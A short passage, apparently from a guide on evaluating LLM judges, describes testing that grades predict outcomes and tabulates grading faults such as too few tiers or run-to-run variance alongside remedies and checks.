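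A reasonable compromise is to grade every answer separately, discard those below the pass mark, and compare only the answers that tie for first place. To test these comparisons, one can subtract the losing answer's outcome from the winner's for each prompt and check that the average difference is above zero. If the judge also states its confidence, each level of confidence can serve as a tier, and the difference should rise from one level to the next. Landesberg found that GPT-5's probabilities that one answer was better were off by 0.12 on average when the model was asked to state them, and by 0.27 when they were read from its internal calculations.

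### Match the repair to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring grades have similar outcomes | Merge them | Every remaining step passes on new data |
| Grades are too high or too low overall | Isotonic regression, or a clear description of the top and bottom grades | Predicted pass rates match those of new items in each tier |
| Too few grades | Offer about seven to eleven | Tie-aware accuracy rises |
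| The judge leans one way but prints the same grade | Probability-weighted average | It beats the printed grade with ties broken at random |
| Grades vary from run to run | Average several gradings | Steps between tiers of averaged grades pass the outcome test |
| Answers to the same prompt tie | Compare them directly, in both orders | Captured gain rises with the number of candidates used in practice |
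| Higher grades have worse outcomes, and new data confirm it | Change the rubric or the judge | The new grades pass the whole test |
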